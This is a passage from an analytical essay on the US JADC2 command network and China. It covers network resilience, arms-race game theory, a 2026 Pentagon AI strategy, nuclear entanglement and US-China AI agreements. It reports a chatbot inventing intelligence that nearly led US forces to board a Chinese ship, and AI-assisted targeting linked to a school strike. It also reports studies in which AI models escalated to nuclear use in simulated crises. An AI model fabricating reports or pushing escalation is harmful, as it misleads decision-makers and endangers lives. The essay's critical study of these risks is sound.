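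This model supports part of the case for JADC2, because the pilot and the battery still need to understand each other's data, but it gives much less support to a single network that covers everything. A few months later, Dougherty's *Confronting Chaos* (2021) proposed connecting "enough sensors to enough shooters" through a confederation of small networks, each able to work alone. He warned that the Pentagon's programmes overemphasised constant, long-range, high-capacity links, and that pursuing both those links and resilience could produce an incoherent or unaffordable design.

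Damaging China's networks to the same degree may be the weakest part of the plan. The PLA's main land network runs on fibre-optic cable, almost entirely separate from the civilian system, and Dahm judges it hard to disrupt or destroy. US forces, arriving from across an ocean, would depend much more on radio and satellites. If both sides lost those links near the Chinese coast, China would still have its cables. The idea works better farther from the coast, where Chinese ships and aircraft also need radio and satellites.

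### The wrong war, and Mosaic Warfare

Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, object to the purpose of JADC2 as well as its design. In *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War* (Breaking Defense, 2021), they argue that China is steadily gaining territory and influence by actions short of war and is less likely to start a large war. A network for massing missiles against a fleet is of little use when paramilitary boats crowd a neighbour's fishermen off a reef. They also think the Pentagon should have learned from "network-centric warfare", its failed attempt in the 2000s to give commanders a complete picture of a theatre.

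This is a fair warning about spending, but a less convincing reason to neglect the big war. China would attack the networks hardest in that war, and a United States that looked unable to fight it would also find it harder to resist the smaller moves.

Clark and Patt favour something closer to Mosaic Warfare, a concept from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA. The United States would divide its forces into more units, with just enough communication between them to combine in different ways. Software would help commanders assemble a force for each mission from the units within reach. To stop the destroyer, it might pair a drone's radar with an Army battery, or with a submarine if the battery lost contact. Chinese commanders would have to prepare for many more possible attacks, which should slow their decisions. In the four-link example, the aim is to keep several options at each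 link without making them all depend on one shared layer.

Mosaic Warfare is not a complete alternative to JADC2, and some people count it as part of the same effort. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) describes it as a set of DARPA projects for joining equipment that normally can't work together, and lists it among the components that will support JADC2. Mosaic Warfare also has its own weak points, because it depends on compatible radios, software that can run without a distant headquarters, and enough spare units nearby to recombine.

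### Mission command on paper and in practice

The Pentagon has already accepted much of this criticism. Its 2022 strategy requires commanders to delegate through mission command, and calls for them and their staffs to train "aggressively" with their sensors and communications badly damaged or completely disabled. Dahm complained in 2024 that a GAO description of JADC2 did not mention redundancy or resilience, but the public summary of the strategy had called for both in 2022.

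Getting commanders to behave this way is harder. McGiffin, an Army captain who teaches at West Point, points out that mission command developed because senior commanders were too far from the fighting to see what was happening. JADC2 would give them a nearly live picture and therefore a reason to make the decisions themselves. McGiffin concludes that the military will have to modify mission command to get the full benefit of JADC2. Dougherty, by contrast, worries that constant video and satellite links have already weakened junior officers' initiative. Clark and Patt, in *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, want the network to serve local commanders.

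Dougherty has the stronger argument where China is concerned. Central control works best in peacetime and in small wars, when nobody is jamming the network, so officers could get years of practice with it and very little practice working without it. His remedy also has a drawback. A crew under fire has little attention for coordinating other units, so Dougherty would hand much of that work to software. AI would then matter as much as it does in JADC2, but it would have to run on the ship or in the truck.

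Other supporters of JADC2 want to narrow it and deliver it sooner. In an undated paper, Hudson Institute authors from three services call it the best path to deterring China, partly because planned new weapons will arrive too late to change the balance before 2030. They ask for a "Manhattan Project-like focus" but reject the Pentagon's top-down approach, which they doubt will produce results this decade. Under their plan, leaders would choose a few important military problems, chiefly in the Indo-Pacific, and the troops who face them would work out which sensors and weapons to connect. Clark and Patt (2022) agree that there is neither time nor money for universal interoperability, and want to use JADC2 to integrate the forces already in the field.

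This seems the more realistic course, given how slowly the wider programme has moved. Indo-Pacific Command already has a project roughly like this, the Joint Fires Network, which Kim describes as sharing live targeting data among US and allied forces. A narrow project is also easier to test. The command could take a single job, such as sinking ships in the Taiwan Strait, turn off the satellites during an exercise and count how many simulated strikes still get through. In 2024 Dahm asked for a similar but much larger assessment of how the American and Chinese networks would fare against each other, because he thinks even the two militaries do not understand this well.

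## The push for speed and the risk of an arms race

American officials justify faster command partly by pointing to China. They have also described China's work on faster command as a response to JADC2. If they are right on both counts, each country's programme gives the other a reason to continue, and neither government can easily stop first.

### Who is reacting to whom?

The evidence for this chain of reactions is weaker for the more recent links. PLA officers clearly built their doctrine by studying American wars, since they describe doing so in their own textbooks. The Pentagon developed JADC2 with Chinese forces in mind, although it would have needed to fix its incompatible networks anyway. The newest link is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare (MDPW), a PLA concept that the Pentagon first reported in 2022.

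Under MDPW, the PLA would use a command network with big data and AI to find weak points in the US operational system quickly, then combine forces from several domains to strike them. For example, software might detect that a carrier group's aircraft all depend on one satellite relay. Commanders could then coordinate a jammer, a hacking unit and a missile brigade to attack the relay.

US officials say the PLA is developing MDPW because it needs to counter JADC2, according to C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* (2023). Armada International's *MDO With Chinese Characteristics* (2023) also treats JADC2 as the target, but infers this from the Pentagon's wording. A US Army report, as summarised in Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Report*, says instead that the PLA adopted MDPW in 2021 to carry out its own systems approach to war, which Kim traces to the early 1990s.

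MDPW may still be a reaction to JADC2. Solen (2020) argued in *Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations* that Beijing's view of the US plans' feasibility would affect whether it tried to counter them. But the similarity between MDPW and JADC2 proves little, since two militaries with access to the same technology could arrive at similar ideas. A PLA document giving JADC2 as the reason for MDPW would be much better evidence than American officials' word.

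### Two versions of the race

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. Faster command is a good example, because a network that finds Chinese missile launchers quickly would help the United States defend Taiwan but would also help it carry out a surprise attack on those launchers. Officers in Beijing can't tell which use the United States intends.

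How hard the dilemma is to escape depends on what each side wants most. Suppose each government chooses between slower command with more human review and faster command with less. The tables below illustrate this choice as two games with invented scores, where 4 is a side's best outcome and 1 its worst. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, used the same two games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

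Illustration 1: being faster alone is best (a prisoner's dilemma)

| | China slower | China faster |
|---|---|---|
| **US slower** | US 3, China 3 | US 1, China 4 |
| **US faster** | US 4, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

Here the United States does better by going fast, whatever China does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if China is slow, and 2 instead of 1 if China is fast. China faces the same choice, so both go fast and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had stayed slow.

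Illustration 2: shared restraint is best (a stag hunt)

| | China slower | China faster |
|---|---|---|
| **US slower** | US 4, China 4 | US 1, China 3 |
| **US faster** | US 3, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

Now each side wants to match the other. If Washington puts the probability that China will stay slow at p, slower command is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, on average, and faster command is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slower command is better when p is above one half, so inspections or a record of kept promises can solve the problem by raising p.

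The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 1 + 2p for slower command and 2 + 2p for faster, so faster command scores one point higher at every value of p. Even if Washington had perfect proof that China was holding back, it would still gain by cheating. The two sides can escape the dilemma only by changing the scores, for instance by punishing whoever cheats. Verification can help them do this, but it isn't enough by itself.

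Cooperation can also fail in a stag hunt. If being caught slow were a disaster, with a payoff of −5 instead of 1, slower command would be the better choice only when p was above 7/8. A military that expects a war to open with an attack on its networks may see its own situation as close to this one.

Which table is more accurate depends partly on how much time human review takes. Much of the speed that the Pentagon reports from Maven comes from delivering satellite images sooner, which doesn't require less review. If review causes only a small part of the delay, cutting it gains little. It also matters how often the faster systems make mistakes and whom those mistakes harm. A mistaken attack that starts an unwanted war would hurt the faster side too, which suggests the stag hunt. Finally, it matters whether either side could see what the other had chosen. Satellites can count missile silos,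 but they can't see a software setting that requires human approval, and an officer could change that setting in seconds.

President Trump talks as if the first table is correct. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports his statement that "whoever wins AI wins", and he argues that slowing down would help China catch up. But his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that keeping a human involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". Each may be right about a different kind of decision. Tracking ships sooner than the enemy is an advantage worth racing for, but it is much harder to see what either government would gain by letting a machine start a war.

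### Using AI before it is reliable

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, argued for speed in the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, a memorandum dated 9 January, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which usually means how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend. He also does not estimate either risk or say what error rate would change his mind.

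Hegseth therefore wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law, and officials are to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He orders measurements of speed, usage, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models, but none specifically of mistakes. The memorandum mentions an "AI arms race" without naming China.

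The strategy covers office software as well as weapons. Hegseth's trade-off is easy to accept for a tool that drafts travel claims, but harder for Agent Network, one of his seven lead projects, which would build AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command reportedly used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US aircraft took off and special forces gathered to board the ship. Then a senior analyst reread the report and found it entirely unfounded, and the military called off the operation. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, retells this from a CNN report with four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and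 China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

If the account is accurate, one person's second check kept US troops from boarding a Chinese ship on the basis of information a chatbot had made up. That is a strong argument for keeping such checks, though one case can't show how often these errors happen.

The Iran war is also the largest example so far of AI-assisted targeting. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds. People could still have checked each one. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in eight-hour shifts, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. But at this rate, a shortage of reviewers could quickly become a problem.

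One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The system reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

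These explanations can all be partly true. An old database may list a school as a military building, software may pass the entry on, and a hurried officer may approve it. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't say how much AI contributed.

The campaign is a poor guide to a war with China. Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not attack American satellites and networks on anything like the scale the PLA plans for. The Iran campaign shows how fast US command can operate when its networks mostly work.

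### Hitting the networks first

A reliable system could still make war more likely. In *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019), the American political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues that the more a military gains from its digital networks, the more it loses when they fail. Its enemy therefore has a reason to attack the networks first, and the military, knowing this, has a reason to attack before it loses them.

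Suppose two fleets can each hit ten ships a day with working networks and two without. Whoever breaks the other's network first has an advantage of ten to two. In a crisis, each admiral would worry that waiting another night would leave their own fleet able to hit only two. If each fleet could still hit eight ships a day without its network, striking first would be much less tempting, because the advantage would be only ten to eight. Training to fight with damaged networks would therefore make a crisis safer and improve the odds in a war.

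The incentive to attack early may also be stronger for China, whose land cables are harder to attack than American radio and satellite links. Washington could therefore have more to fear from an early attack.

Governments can resist the pressure Schneider describes. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Moscow had chosen war for other reasons. Network attacks are a natural way to open a war that a government has already decided to fight, but it is less clear that fear of losing a network would push a government into a war it didn't otherwise want.

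### When a satellite also serves nuclear forces

Some systems that an enemy would attack to disrupt US command also serve US nuclear forces. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, calls this entanglement in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). For example, US infrared satellites watch for nuclear missiles but also help to shoot down conventional ones. China might blind a satellite so that its conventional missiles could get through, and the United States could mistake this for preparation for a nuclear attack.

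The US satellites that carry nuclear orders on extremely high frequencies also carry messages for ordinary forces. If the PLA jammed those bands only to cut off a carrier group, it could also disrupt part of the US system for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among those that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

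American strikes could cause the same alarm in Beijing. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a US attack on its launchers or command posts could look like an attempt to disarm China's nuclear force.

These satellites supported both nuclear and conventional operations long before 2019, so JADC2 did not create entanglement. Its fourth line of effort calls for closer links with NC3, but the effect depends on details that are not public. Sharing warning data with more headquarters could be harmless, but making nuclear and conventional orders depend on the same software would give an enemy's hackers a route from one to the other.

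AI could leave less time to sort out such a mistake. US and Chinese security experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could give either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

Supporters of JADC2 reasonably reply that better information can prevent panic. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because five seemed too few for a real attack and ground radars had not confirmed them. More sensors could help an officer in his position tell a jammed satellite from a destroyed one. An enemy also has less reason to attack networks that can survive the attack.

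This reply works if commanders use the time they gain to check the information they receive. If a network delivers a warning ten minutes earlier, a president has ten more minutes to think, unless the military has planned to respond ten minutes sooner.

### AI models in simulated crises

Researchers can't safely test this in a real crisis, so some have tested AI models in simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises with 329 turns in all. The models could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games but rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks. No model gave in or withdrew, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end but became far more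 aggressive when it faced a deadline.

The deadline result is the most relevant to the push for speed, but a deadline in a game changes what a player can still win, which is different from having two minutes to read a radar screen. Models also don't get tired or frightened. The games were all in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out, and newer models have since replaced all three that played them.

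*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models agreed with the experts on a good deal, but they could be more aggressive, and their answers changed significantly when the scenario changed.

Both experiments are good reasons not to let these models make decisions on their own. They are much weaker evidence about a US-China war, in which frightened people with much to lose would make the decisions, perhaps with AI advice. Neither experiment tested whether a model's advice changed a commander's decisions.

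### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest restraint concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement covers the decision to launch but not the AI that might analyse a warning or recommend a response.

Other restraints on nuclear forces have weakened since then. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and China tested a missile over the Pacific in July, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). In its 2025 report on China, the Pentagon said it intended to open a wider range of talks with the PLA on strategic stability and avoiding clashes.

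Talks on AI have moved faster. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round. In September the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. The announcement came eight days after CNN's story about the cargo ship, but neither government has connected the two. Huxiu reports that the channel was still a concept in late September, and that the two sides had not settled who decides when an incident is serious enough to report.

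The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

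Even Bessent's version can be interpreted broadly, because an officer who only wrote the rules for a strike months earlier could count as involved.

The September measures have no enforcement or verification, and Lonergan compares them to the voluntary steps that Washington and Moscow took in the Cold War to avoid misunderstandings. Such steps could help in the stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other, but they would do little to stop a race in which each side still wants to be the only one that is faster. Perry World House thinks agreements that cover AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier to reach than agreements on either one alone. That seems plausible for the decision to launch, which neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any wish to hand to a machine.
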